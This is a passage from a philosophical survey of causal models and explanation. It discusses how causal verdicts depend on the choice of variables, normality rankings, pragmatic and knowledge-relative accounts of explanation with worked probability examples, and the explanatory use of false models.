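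Another test is whether the verdict settles as one adds variables. If a causal claim keeps switching between true and false as the model becomes more detailed, a lawyer could reasonably object when her opponent stops at the seventh model because it favours the opponent's client. If the verdict stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that extra variables matter only when they change the pattern of causal paths. In the forest fire example, adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the larger fire still leaves two paths, one from the lightning and one from the match. By contrast, adding SH and BH to the bottle example creates a new path, from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's miss.

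Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, found that the verdict on whether one variable causes another can keep changing as variables are added, even if each addition leaves every claim about interventions on the old variables unchanged. Suppose A and B are both 1 and neither affects the other. Add a variable X, which is in fact 1, and let B become 0 if A and X are both 0. Unless we intervene on X, A and B behave as they did before. But if we hold X at 0, B depends on A, so A has become a cause of B. Next add a variable Y that copies X, and let B be 0 only when A, X and Y are all 0, or when A is 1 but X and Y differ. A is then no longer a cause, because to make B depend on A we must set both X and Y to 0, and if X then returns to its actual value while Y stays at 0, B becomes 0 even though A is 1. Adding another pair of variables would repeat the cycle,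 and this can continue without end.

Halpern calls this disconcerting but doesn't think it matters in practice, because it depends on the new variables taking unusual values. If it is always abnormal for an added variable to depart from its equation, then adding variables can change the verdict on a single factor only once, from "cause" to "not a cause", as happened with Billy's throw. Halpern admits that this assumption about normality is strong.

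Halpern and Hitchcock had already introduced normality for another reason. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this puts in an antidote, and the victim survives. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts, so the equation has the same form as the one for a forest that burns if there is lightning or a dropped match. Yet most people say that the lightning and the match both caused the fire, and that the antidote did not cause the survival. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that equations alone don't determine what caused what. They add a ranking of situations by how normal they are, and allow comparisons only with situations at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning someone's coffee is less normal than not doing so, which rules out the comparison that made the antidote a cause.

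The ranking can reflect statistics, morals or local rules. In one experiment that Halpern and Hitchcock cite, a university department let administrative assistants but not professors take pens from the office, and people were more inclined to call a professor's taking a pen a cause than an assistant's. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller could make any claim of actual causation false by choosing a suitable ranking. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that adding such rankings does not fix the approach, and that no theory built from structural equations in this way can be a complete account of what we mean when we say that one event caused another. Whether or not Nappo is right, Halpern's stability result makes the choice of variables less arbitrary only by relying on a second choice, of what counts as normal.

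### When two sets of variables disagree

In the examples so far, the larger set of variables has been the better one. Halpern takes a harder case from the philosopher Brad Weslake. Three switches control a lamp, and each can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Suppose the first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. Did the first switch help to light it?

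One refinement of the model adds, for each position, a variable that records whether at least two switches are in it. The lamp is on if any of these variables is 1. The lamp is then on because the other two switches agree, so the first switch is not a cause. Another refinement adds, for each position, a variable that records whether *no* switch is in it. If a position is empty, the three switches share the other two positions, so at least two agree, and the lamp is on in the same cases as before. But in this model, the lamp is on because no switch is at 0. The first switch contributes to that, and on Halpern and Pearl's definition it is a cause.

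Both refinements correctly predict what would happen if anyone moved any of the switches. Halpern says that such variables help a modeller structure a story and need not correspond to anything physical. If the lamp contains three relays, each of which closes when two switches agree on a particular position, the first set of variables is the right one because it describes real parts. But if a chip looks up the answer in a table of all 27 combinations, neither set describes anything in the lamp. Then "the lamp is on partly because of the first switch" may be true relative to one set and false relative to the other, with no further fact to determine which is right. This is the most convincing kind of case for relativity, though the two sides still agree about the result of moving any of the switches.

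Hall thinks this kind of relativity leads to absurdity. Suppose A causes B and D causes E, the two pairs are unrelated, and all four variables are 1. We can replace A with X, which is 1 if A and D are equal and 0 otherwise. Since A is 1 exactly when X and D are equal, we can write an equation for B in terms of X and D, and D comes out as a cause of B. Hall calls this "plainly silly", and no less silly if the claim is made relative to a model.

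Halpern answers with two stories about an opinion poll. In the first, Alice asks Betty which party she prefers, David asks Edward, and an official records the results. David's report does not affect what the official records for Betty. In the second, nobody asks Betty. Xavier learns from a friend only that Betty and Edward have the same preference, and the official infers Betty's preference from that and David's report. Here David's report helps cause the entry for Betty, as the model with X implies.

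Halpern is right about the second story, but Hall's complaint is about the first. In that story, the entry for Betty would have stayed the same if David had reported the other party, but the model with X implies that it would have changed. Halpern and Hitchcock's own rule therefore excludes that model. One could defend it by insisting that a proper intervention on David's report must keep X fixed, but this would mean changing Alice's report too. The dispute would then be about what counts as acting on one variable alone, like the one between Sofia and Omar.

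### Strevens and Woodward on the relativity of causes

James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* is the fullest statement of interventionism, the theory that X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. Woodward defines causes relative to a set of variables V. X is a direct cause of Y relative to V if some intervention on X would change Y while interventions hold every other variable in V fixed. X is a contributing cause of Y relative to V if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables off that chain are held fixed at some values.

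Strevens, whose kairetic account starts from a true causal model, objected in 2007 that relativizing causal claims to a choice of variables makes causation depend on one's perspective. According to McCain's *Interventionism Defended* (2015), Woodward replied in 2008 that his definition had described when a set of variables correctly *represents* X as a contributing cause of Y. On this account, X is a contributing cause, without qualification, if at least one set of variables correctly represents it as one.

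Strevens answered that this works only if adding variables to a set never removes a cause. Otherwise, X could count as a cause merely because someone had left out a variable. Actual causation fails this requirement, since Billy's throw is a cause in the model with three variables but not in the one with five. Woodward, however, was defining a general relation between variables, and in both models whether Billy throws *can* affect whether the bottle shatters, so Strevens needed a different counterexample.

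Strevens imagined a careless experimenter who tests whether drinking bottled water causes heart disease by feeding people salty food to make them drink more of it. The salt hardens their arteries, so heart disease rises along with water consumption. Strevens argued that, relative to a set of variables containing only salty food, water and heart disease, feeding people salt counts as an intervention on water, so water counts as a cause of heart disease. Adding a variable for hardened arteries shows that salt also affects the heart by a route that doesn't pass through water. Relative to this larger set, feeding people salt is not an intervention on water, and water no longer counts as a cause.

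McCain replies that salt was not an intervention on water even relative to the smaller set of variables. One could lock people in a room with a fixed amount of water and vary how much salty food they eat. Their rates of heart disease would change although their water intake did not, so salt is a direct cause of heart disease even when the set omits arteries. Strevens had also described a harder case, in which salty food leads people to drink either bottled water or red wine, and the wine offsets the salt's harm. McCain answers that one could make people drink so much water that they don't drink the wine. Varying the salt would then change their rate of heart disease, with water again fixed.

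These replies succeed against the examples, and they also weaken the charge that causation depends on perspective. What settles whether water causes heart disease, relative to the smaller set, is how arteries and wine behave, and neither is in the set. Choosing variables fixes which question one is asking, while the answer depends on the rest of the world. McCain's further claim, that no argument of this kind could succeed, is less secure. Halpern cites a 2014 paper in which Frederick Eberhardt showed that, on Woodward's definition, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause even for general claims such as "smoking causes cancer", and McCain does not discuss it. (That Woodward defines interventions in terms of causes is a separate complaint.)

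*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) argues that Woodward should not have given up variable relativity. Without it, interventionism has two concepts of an unmediated cause, which apply to different cases. Yet within any given set of variables, the two concepts never lead to different conclusions about what one could change by manipulating what. The distinction between them is therefore a defect in a theory that is supposed to supply causal concepts useful for working out how to change things.

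How persuasive this is depends on what we want from a theory of causation. Someone deciding whether to press a switch is no worse off if "direct cause" always means "direct relative to the variables on my list". But the doctors who gave up the stress theory of ulcers thought they had discovered what causes ulcers. Usefulness for manipulation does not explain why the earlier theory was wrong about patients it was too late to treat.

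### Relativity to what might have happened

McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that the choice of variables does not settle whether a model's equations are correct. Suppose a pigeon pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks at it. We could model this with one variable for whether the chip is red, another for whether she pecks, and an equation that makes them equal. The model is accurate only if two conditionals are true: if the chip were red, she would peck, and if it were not red, she would not.

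The second is true, but the first depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed how the factory works, a chip can be red only by being scarlet, so she would peck. If the chip could have been any colour, it could have been crimson, and then she would have ignored it. The variables, their meanings and the situation are the same in both cases, but the model is accurate relative to only the first range of possibilities. McDonald calls such a range a modal profile.

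Which variables are permissible also depends on the modal profile. Modellers usually require a variable's values to cover all the alternatives, and "scarlet or cyan" does so only if we take the factory for granted. They also usually require the values of one variable to exclude each other and different variables to represent distinct things. Suppose one switch controls two lamps, and a single piece of wire can complete only one circuit at a time. If we hold the wiring fixed, "lamp 1 on" and "lamp 2 on" exclude each other and belong to the same variable. If someone could have added another piece of wire, each lamp needs its own variable.

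This relativity is a problem for the common rule that C caused E if it did so in at least one accurate model. The rule implies that the chip's being red caused the pigeon to peck, but being red seems too general to be the cause. Worse, suppose the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. He could not have done both, because the greenhouse is unlocked only during the twenty minutes when biscuits are available on the far side of the palace. There is an accurate model of those arrangements in which his eating biscuits killed the plant, so the rule counts it as a cause.

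McDonald's solution is to accept that actual causation is relative to a modal profile. In the plant example, eating biscuits killed the plant given the locks and the timetable, but not given that the person could in principle have eaten them while watering it. Once we choose a modal profile, what causes what is not up to us. McDonald therefore describes the view as realist, although it gives up a uniquely correct causal structure.

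One can accept these examples without concluding that causal claims hold relative to a choice of variables. "Red" is an imprecise instruction for an intervention, because someone who makes a chip red must give it a particular shade. If we replace the variable with one for the exact shade, both sides agree that the pigeon pecks at scarlet and at nothing else. They differ only about which shades to consider. A defender of a single true structure can say that the precise relation is the real one, and that "red" summarises it well in the yard and badly elsewhere. This reply is less useful to people who do not know the precise relation and can only choose among summaries. McDonald suggests that people ordinarily prefer summaries that remain reliable in everyday surroundings, because they can act on these without keeping track of factories and locks.

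### Verdicts that survive simplification

The opposite reaction is to require that causal verdicts not depend on details that a modeller could leave out. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, gives an example with two politicians. A tax cut needs one more vote. Donors have paid both Sammy and Tammy to support it. Sammy votes yes, so Tammy is free to vote no and please her constituents. The payment to Sammy caused the tax cut to pass, and the payment to Tammy did not. Let PS and PT stand for the payments to Sammy and Tammy, VS and VT for their votes in favour, and T for the tax cut's passing:

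VS = PS

VT = min(PT, 1 − PS)

T = max(VS, VT)

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the payment to Sammy is a cause. If we hold Tammy's vote at 0, as it actually was, the tax cut passes if donors pay Sammy and fails if they do not.

Gallow then simplifies the model in ways that he thinks should be harmless. The donors did pay Tammy, so we can take that for granted and replace PT with 1, just as people explain why a match lit without mentioning oxygen. The equation for Tammy's vote becomes VT = 1 − PS. Her vote is now an intermediate step between PS and T, and we can remove it by writing T = max(VS, 1 − PS). The remaining equations are still correct, but the model no longer has a variable for Tammy's vote, so we can't hold her vote fixed. If donors don't pay Sammy, the tax cut passes whatever value we give VS, so on the same definition the payment to Sammy no longer counts as a cause.

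Gallow considers this a fault in the definition. He calls a variable inessential if removing it by rules like these leaves the model correct, and he requires that removing an inessential variable not change a verdict. He says that no existing theory based on causal models meets this requirement, and he builds one that does. His theory starts from cases in which an unbroken chain of departures from the normal state links cause to effect, and weakens that relation just enough to meet the requirement.

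Two simpler rules would give a verdict that isn't relative to a model. The first counts C as a cause if it is a cause in at least one correct model, and the second only if it is a cause in all of them. Gallow points out that the first rule makes it hard to show that something is not a cause, because one would have to check every correct model, and the second makes it just as hard to show that something is a cause. If verdicts never change between correct models, checking one model is enough to show either.

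Gallow's requirement still leaves much to the modeller's judgment. It protects verdicts only against the removal of inessential variables. Like Halpern and Hitchcock, he also needs a distinction between normal and abnormal values, which he does not try to define in general. His notion of correctness is stricter than theirs. A model containing only the two payments and the result, with the equation T = max(PS, PT), is right about every intervention on those variables. Halpern and Hitchcock would say that it has correct equations but too few variables. Gallow calls the corresponding model in his own example incorrect, because it implies that the two causes work along separate paths when the paths actually meet. Knowing whether a small model is correct therefore requires knowing about paths outside it, which brings back much of what relativity to variables was meant to avoid.

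Laura Franklin-Hall raises a different problem in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016). Interventionists have claimed that their theory shows why a broad explanation is sometimes better than a detailed one. When a different pigeon, one that pecks at anything red, pecks at a scarlet chip, "because the chip was red" seems a better explanation than "because the chip was scarlet". Interventionists say the first is better because it more accurately describes when the pigeon would peck. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" wrongly implies that the pigeon would not peck at a crimson chip.

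Franklin-Hall argues that this defence works only because the interventionist has already picked the variables to compare. If the detailed explanation uses a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan", it is accurate about both, and there is no reason to prefer "red". If any variable is allowed, the most accurate one separates circumstances in which the pigeon pecks from those in which it doesn't. Without a principled restriction on variables, the interventionist either has no reason to prefer the broad explanation or must prefer one so broad that it explains hardly anything.

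A natural restriction requires a variable's values to cover every alternative, which excludes "scarlet or cyan". But McDonald's yard shows that whether the values cover every alternative depends on which possibilities are open. McDonald (2022), in *Actual Causation*, treats this as an advantage of relativism, and argues that it helps to defend the principle that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. That makes the preference for "red" depend on where the explainer expects to use the explanation. Someone who keeps a pigeon next to the factory can say "scarlet" and never be proved wrong, while someone who buys chips from many suppliers needs to know that crimson also works.

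## The view that explanations are relative to a question and a state of knowledge

The two pigeon keepers at the end of the previous section need different explanations of the same peck. Several philosophers and computer scientists hold that what someone is asking and what she already knows help determine whether an explanation is good, not only how to phrase it.

### Why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, claims that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe the three parts of such a question in his theory. The topic is the fact the asker wants explained, for example that a conductor is warped. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind, including the topic itself. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "why Adam and not someone else?" or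 "why the apple and not something else?". If the apple was the only fruit within reach, that answers the second question but not the first. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. Someone who asks why the conductor is warped may want to know what event bent it, or what purpose somebody had in bending it.

A question arises only if the asker's background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the other members of the contrast class are false, without ruling out every relevant answer. Judging the answers is a separate step that uses the scientific theories accepted in that context.

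Van Fraassen illustrates the role of context with a story. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at teatime. His host explains the shadow by the tower's height, which he had chosen in honour of Marie Antoinette, one foot for each year of the age she would have reached. That night a housemaid gives the guest a different reason for the height. She says the host had killed a woman he loved and vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. Her account seems to reverse the host's explanation by using the shadow to explain the tower.

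The story does not show that context can reverse the direction of causation. On the maid's account, the host's plan made the tower high, and he formed that plan before there was any shadow. Everything she says fits a causal model in which the plan determines the height and the height determines the shadow. Shortening the shadow with a floodlight would not have shortened the tower. Her question and the guest's are about different parts of the same model.

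### What limits relevance

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that the theory allows almost anything to explain almost anything. For any two truths, one can choose a relevance relation that holds only between them, and there is then a question about one truth to which the other is the only answer. In their example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A correct description of the planets' positions that day would count as an answer.

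Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that this misreads the theory. In a passage they quote, van Fraassen states that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". The science of the day determines which factors can matter, and the asker's interests select among them. The stars are not among these factors in modern science, so a scientist should reject the question about Kennedy rather than look for the best astrological answer.

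This saves the theory from triviality by making accepted science the standard. Lloyd and Anderson accept this consequence. They argue that people can find out which relations are objective only through their theories, and that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding the stars ought not to reject the question. They make a similar point about Railton's ideal explanatory text. Scientists can learn what the text contains only by consulting the theories they accept, so believing in it does not change which explanations they give.

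Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, present van Fraassen with a dilemma. If he puts no constraints on what counts as relevant, anything can count as an explanation. If he does, he must admit that explanation has an objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe, which he does not want to do because he thinks science need only fit the observable facts. One reply is that accepted theories supply the constraints, but this avoids the dilemma only if one accepts that the doctors of 1950 explained stomach ulcers well when they blamed stress.

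In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (1984), Peter Achinstein made the opposite objection, that the theory is not genuinely pragmatic. He has a point, because once the three parts of the question and the accepted science are fixed, it no longer matters who is asking.

Accepted science is also not specific enough as a standard for people without the true causal model. It rules out the stars as a cause, but it allows that both lightning and matches start fires, and it may allow either of two correlated variables to cause the other. Ranking the remaining explanations requires a more detailed description of what the asker knows.

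### Making a fact less surprising

In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors described explanations as relative to what a person already knows. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) uses his example of two people who ask why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. One knows that asbestos causes cancer but not where he worked, so for her the explanation is that he spent years in asbestos manufacturing. The other already knows about his job, so the explanation is that asbestos causes lung cancer.

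For Gärdenfors, an explanation makes the fact less surprising than it was. Let Pr be the inquirer's present beliefs, and let Pr⁻ be the beliefs closest to them in which she is not yet certain of the explanandum P. Then E explains P if:

- Pr(P) = 1, so she is certain of P
- 0 < Pr(E) < 1, so she does not already know whether E is true
- Pr⁻(P | E) > Pr⁻(P), so learning E would have made P more likely

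The explanatory power of E is the size of the increase, Pr⁻(P | E) − Pr⁻(P).

These conditions do not refer to any causal model, true or otherwise, which is also their main fault. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and a barometer falls before 90 per cent of the rainy days and 10 per cent of the dry ones. A fall raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.79, so under these conditions the barometer explains the rain, with a power of 0.49. Halpern and Pearl object that forcing the barometer to rise would not stop the rain. They also report a defect that Urszula Chajewska and Halpern had noticed. The conditions count "Victoria is tanned and her front door is green" as an explanation of why Victoria is tanned, with the greatest possible power, because it contains the fact to be explained.

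### A set of candidate models

Halpern and Pearl also make explanation relative to what the inquirer knows, but they replace the rise in probability with causation. They represent her knowledge as a set K of pairs (M, u), where M is a causal model and u is a context that fixes everything the model takes from outside, such as whether lightning strikes. K contains every pair she considers possible, so she can be unsure about the facts, the equations or both.

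Halpern has since revised the conditions. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) uses a version in which X=x explains P relative to K if it meets the first four conditions below. The explanation is nontrivial if it also meets the last. The notation (M, u) ⊨ P means that P is true in model M in context u.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| EX1(a) | If (M, u) ∈ K and (M, u) ⊨ X=x ∧ P, then some conjunct of X=x, perhaps together with other facts, is a cause of P in (M, u) | Wherever the explanation and the explanandum are both true, part of the explanation helps to cause the explanandum |
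| EX1(b) | (M, u) ⊨ [do(X=x)] P for every (M, u) ∈ K | In every candidate, setting X to x ensures P |
| EX2 | No strict subset of X satisfies EX1(a) and EX1(b) | The explanation contains nothing superfluous |
| EX3 | (M, u) ⊨ X=x ∧ P for some (M, u) ∈ K | The explanation and the explanandum may both be true |
| EX4 | (M, u) ⊨ ¬(X=x) ∧ P for some (M, u) ∈ K | Learning P does not already reveal the explanation |

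In the original version, P must be true in every candidate, and X=x must be a cause of P in every candidate where X=x is true. These conditions are often too strict. Suppose Victoria is tanned and has been to the Canary Islands, but in one candidate it was cloudy there and she got her tan at a salon. Her holiday is then only a partial explanation. Its goodness is the probability that the holiday caused the tan, given that she took it. If the inquirer knows about the tan and the holiday and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the islands were sunny, the goodness is 0.9.

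Goodness uses the inquirer's beliefs after she has learned P. Halpern and Pearl measure explanatory power with her earlier beliefs:

power of X=x = Pr⁻(P is true and X=x causes it | X=x)

The falling barometer scores 0 on this measure because it never causes rain. The example of oxygen shows why they want power as well as goodness. If an inquirer is almost sure that there was oxygen in the forest, "there was oxygen" is very probably true and very probably a cause of the fire. But this explanation has almost no power, because forests with oxygen hardly ever burn.

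### Lightning under two models

The forest fire example from the first section shows how the definition applies when the equations are in doubt. In one candidate model, either lightning (L) or a match (ML) is enough for a fire (F), while in the other the fire needs both.

Suppose an inquirer is sure that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, but does not know what happened. Halpern finds that "lightning struck" and "someone dropped a match" are each explanations for her. If she is instead sure that the fire needs both, only the two together explain it, because lightning would not start a fire without a dropped match. Even then the explanation is trivial, since she can already infer from the fire that both causes were present.

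Now suppose she gives each model a probability of one half. She also thinks that lightning strikes on 10 per cent of days and someone drops a match on 20 per cent, independently of each other and of which model is right. K then has eight members, two models in each of four contexts. Strictly, only the combination of lightning and match now counts as an explanation, since "lightning" fails EX1(b) in some candidates. The result would be the same even if she thought the model that requires both lightning and a match had a one-in-a-million probability of being right, which is a good reason to use the graded measures.

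We find the power of "lightning" by assuming that lightning struck. If either cause is enough, there is a fire and lightning is a cause of it, which contributes 0.5. If the fire needs both, there is a fire only when someone also drops a match, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The power of "lightning" is the sum, 0.6. More generally, if q is the probability that either cause is enough, the power of "lightning" is q + 0.2(1 − q).

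The probability that lightning struck, given the fire, is the probability of lightning and fire together divided by the probability of fire. A fire occurs with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 under the first model and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 under the second, or 0.15 on average. Lightning and fire occur together with probability 0.10 under the first and 0.02 under the second, or 0.06 on average. The probability that lightning struck, given the fire, is therefore 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4.

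| Explanation | Power, if sure that either is enough | Power, if sure that both are needed | Power, with each model at one half | Probability given the fire, with each model at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| A match | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Lightning and a match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |

The match is a more likely explanation than the lightning, but the lightning has slightly more explanatory power. The combination of the two has the most explanatory power and is the least likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that there is no obvious way to resolve this tension between probability and explanatory power.

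Once the inquirer knows about the fire, the goodness of "lightning" is 1. The only remaining candidate in which the fire needs both causes is the one where someone dropped a match, so lightning helped to cause the fire in every remaining candidate in which it struck. On the original definition, "lightning" is therefore a full explanation. The same person with the same opinions gets 0.6 or 1 depending on whether she uses her beliefs from before or after the fire.

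To apply this definition, an inquirer needs only a list of candidate models and a probability for each. The inquirer does not need to know which model is true, so the definition can be used to rank explanations even when they cannot be compared directly with the truth.

### Candidates that are not causal models, or not possible

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass 2025), one of two recent papers that extend the definition, restates it for any theory that specifies what would have happened if things had been different. These include the theories of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, which compare nearby possible worlds instead of using equations. Halpern and Pass also return to Suzy and Billy. Suppose someone finds the broken bottle and thinks that one of three things happened: Suzy threw alone, both threw and Suzy's rock arrived first, or both threw and Billy's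 rock arrived first. Neither throw by itself explains the damage to her, because each occurs in a possibility where it doesn't cause the damage, but the two throws together do explain it. If she is sure that rocks thrown together arrive together, each throw is an explanation on its own.

In a footnote, Halpern and Pass observe that uncertainty about the model can always be converted into uncertainty about the context. In the forest-fire example, add a variable for how dry the wood is, and let F be max(L, ML) if the wood is dry and min(L, ML) if it is damp. The two candidate models are now one model, and the inquirer doesn't know the value of the new variable. Judging an explanation relative to a state of knowledge is then the same as judging it relative to a single large reference model with probabilities attached.

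The candidates can include impossible situations. Halpern asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is that it equals 62² + 23². Another is that it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, since Fermat found that an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves that remainder. Someone who has not checked whether 4373 is prime considers it possible that it is not, although this contradicts arithmetic. Relative to candidates that include such impossible situations, Fermat's answer meets all the conditions. The sum 62² + 23² is at best a partial explanation, because in some candidates 4373 would still have been the sum of two squares if those two numbers had not worked.

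### When the true model is not a candidate

In these examples, the true model is among those the inquirer considers. Suppose instead that rain always comes with the lightning in this forest and puts out anything it lights, so that the true equation is F = ML. An inquirer who considers only the two earlier models still calculates a power of 0.6 for lightning, although its true power is 0.

More observation may at first make things worse. On about 8 days in 100, lightning strikes and no one drops a match. The first such day passes without a fire, which rules out the model in which either cause is enough. She is now wrongly certain that a fire needs both causes, and so that no fire can start without lightning. On about 18 days in 100, someone drops a match and there is no lightning. The first of these days brings a fire, which rules out her other model and leaves K empty. Nothing explains anything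 relative to an empty K, because EX3 requires at least one candidate. She has at least learned that her list was wrong, but the definition doesn't help her make a new one.

She may also never find out. Suppose a hidden common cause produces the correlation between the two normal variables, but her only candidates are that X causes Y and that Y causes X. All three models predict the same observations. If she starts with a probability of one half on each candidate, then as long as she only observes, she will give the false explanation "Y is high because X is high" a probability of about one half.

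Adding a variable for "some other cause" as a precaution can produce explanations out of nothing, as Halpern and Pearl show with the example of a television that has sound but no picture. The only cause the owner knows of is a faulty tube, but she knows that screens sometimes go blank when the tube is fine. As long as this unknown trouble remains part of the context, she cannot cite it, and the blank screen may have no full explanation. Once she gives it its own named variable, it becomes an explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this with invoking gods, and with the medical habit of naming a cluster of symptoms and then citing the name as the cause.

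Their definition deliberately omits any reference to the actual world. They note that one could add such a reference by requiring that the explanation be true and that the actual context be among the candidates, so that K represents knowledge rather than just belief. This would solve the problem in the forest example, but the inquirer cannot tell from her own beliefs whether she meets the requirement.

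### What helps a listener

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, accept that explanations depend on what the inquirer knows, but think that Halpern and Pearl put too much into the definition. In one of their examples, Bob knows that a house that burned down had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought. He doesn't know whether either is the kind of thing that causes fires. If only the thatch mattered, the best answer is "because the roof was thatched". Halpern and Pearl's conditions exclude it, both because Bob already knew about the roof and because in one of his candidates only the drought matters. The person who knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos is in the same position as Bob, so the definition fails to cover one of the cases that motivated it. (Halpern and Pearl do let an explanation include causal information, but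 it must still cite a fact that was unknown.)

In another example, Bob's milk is missing, and he knows that one or both of his flatmates took it. If both did, he wants to know so that he can confront them. But either name alone would explain the loss, so the ban on superfluous detail excludes the answer that names both.

Harding and colleagues keep only the requirements that the explanandum be true and that the explanation cite an actual cause of it. They derive the rest from a model of conversation in three steps. A literal listener hears "P because X=x" and drops every candidate in which X=x is not a cause of P. A speaker who knows the actual situation chooses the message that would lead such a listener to the best action, less the cost of saying it. A more sophisticated listener then asks why she chose that message over the others. If r(a, M, u) is how well action a turns out in the actual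 situation (M, u), the goodness of a message m is

Goodness(m, M, u) = Σ π(a | m) r(a, M, u) − Σ π₀(a) r(a, M, u)

where both sums run over the actions open to the listener, π(a | m) is the probability that he takes action a after hearing m, and π₀(a) is the probability that he takes it if he hears nothing.

Suppose Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but thinks there is a 50% chance that Charlie is also upset about a forgotten birthday, and he has to decide whether to apologise for that too. The right apology is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so without help he can expect 0. Alice tells him, "Because you were late." Bob already knew this, but a helpful Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he infers that it did not and makes the right apology. Her answer therefore has a goodness of 1.

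Several familiar virtues of explanations follow in the same way. Short answers are better when extra words are not worth the effort. New information is usually better than what the listener already knows, but not always. For example, telling someone who is buying chips that the pigeon pecked because the chip was scarlet will mislead him, since he will conclude that crimson would not work.

The account also bears on the rankings of normality that Halpern and Hitchcock added to causal models. When a speaker doesn't know what the listener plans to do, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change whether such things happen. In the forest example, there is lightning on 10 per cent of days and a match on 20 per cent. If a fire needs both, changing whether lightning strikes alters the outcome only on the 20 per cent of days with a match, and changing the match alters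 it only on the 10 per cent with lightning. The rarer cause, lightning, is therefore more useful to mention. If either is enough, the figures are 80 per cent for lightning and 90 per cent for the match, so the more common cause is more useful. Experiments have found that people choose in this way. Halpern and Hitchcock took similar findings as evidence that what caused what depends on what is normal. In Harding and colleagues' account, normality affects only which cause is worth mentioning, so a modeller has less room to decide what caused what by choosing a ranking.

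In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard also object to Halpern and Pearl's measure of goodness because an explanation can score a perfect 1 and be almost certainly false. In the forest example, "lightning and a match" comes close to this, with a goodness of 1 and a probability of 0.13.

Their own account has two limits for people who lack the true model. First, as they admit, all the candidate models must share the same variables. The doctors who blamed ulcers on stress had no variable for a bacterium, and the explanation that helped them most introduced one. Second, and more seriously, their formula uses the reward in the actual situation, and their speaker knows what that situation is. Suppose Alice is mistaken, and Charlie does mind about the birthday. She gives the same answer and Bob draws the same inference, so he makes the wrong apology and the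 goodness of the explanation is −1. Bob trusts her, so he still expects 1 and will not learn otherwise until he has apologised.

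## The view that false models can be adequate for a purpose

Alice's explanation failed Bob because she was wrong about the birthday. But scientists often explain things with models they know are false, and keep using them after more accurate ones become available. Strevens holds that a false assumption in such a model marks a factor that made no difference, and that an accurate model underlies the false one. Other philosophers think that a false model can explain without being a step towards a true one. They judge a model by what people can understand or do with it, so the R in relative adequacy becomes a purpose.

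### Laws that hold only in models

In her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that the laws physicists use to explain things are not true of those things. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of masses m and M at a distance r as GmM/r². This is far from the actual force between two protons, because protons also repel each other electrically, about 10³⁶ times as strongly. The law becomes true if we restrict it to bodies that exert no other force on each other, but then it doesn't apply to protons, or to most of what physicists want to explain. Cartwright concluded that such laws cannot be both true and explanatory.

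The usual reply is that the law correctly describes one component of the total force. Cartwright answered that only the total force is real and that the components are a device for calculating it. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and if they are right, the law is true of protons after all.

Her positive account survives this dispute. On that account, physicists explain a real system by building a model whose parts obey the theory's equations exactly, then deriving behavior close to the real system's. The basic laws are true of the objects in the model. Any laws that are true of real objects only describe how particular things behave, as an engineer's measured curve does for a certain amplifier.

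Cartwright still thinks that an explanation that cites a cause must be true. The passage of an electron explains a track in a cloud chamber only if there was an electron. She can therefore agree with Salmon about stomach ulcers, since stress and bacteria are rival causes. Her argument is about theoretical laws, which epidemiologists and historians seldom cite.

### What a false model can show

Scientists sometimes keep a false assumption even when they could correct it. Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that they do this because the world is too complicated for anyone to understand all at once, and a false assumption can remove complications that hide a pattern. One of her examples is game theory, which biologists use to explain cooperation between bacteria and political scientists use to explain cooperation between governments.

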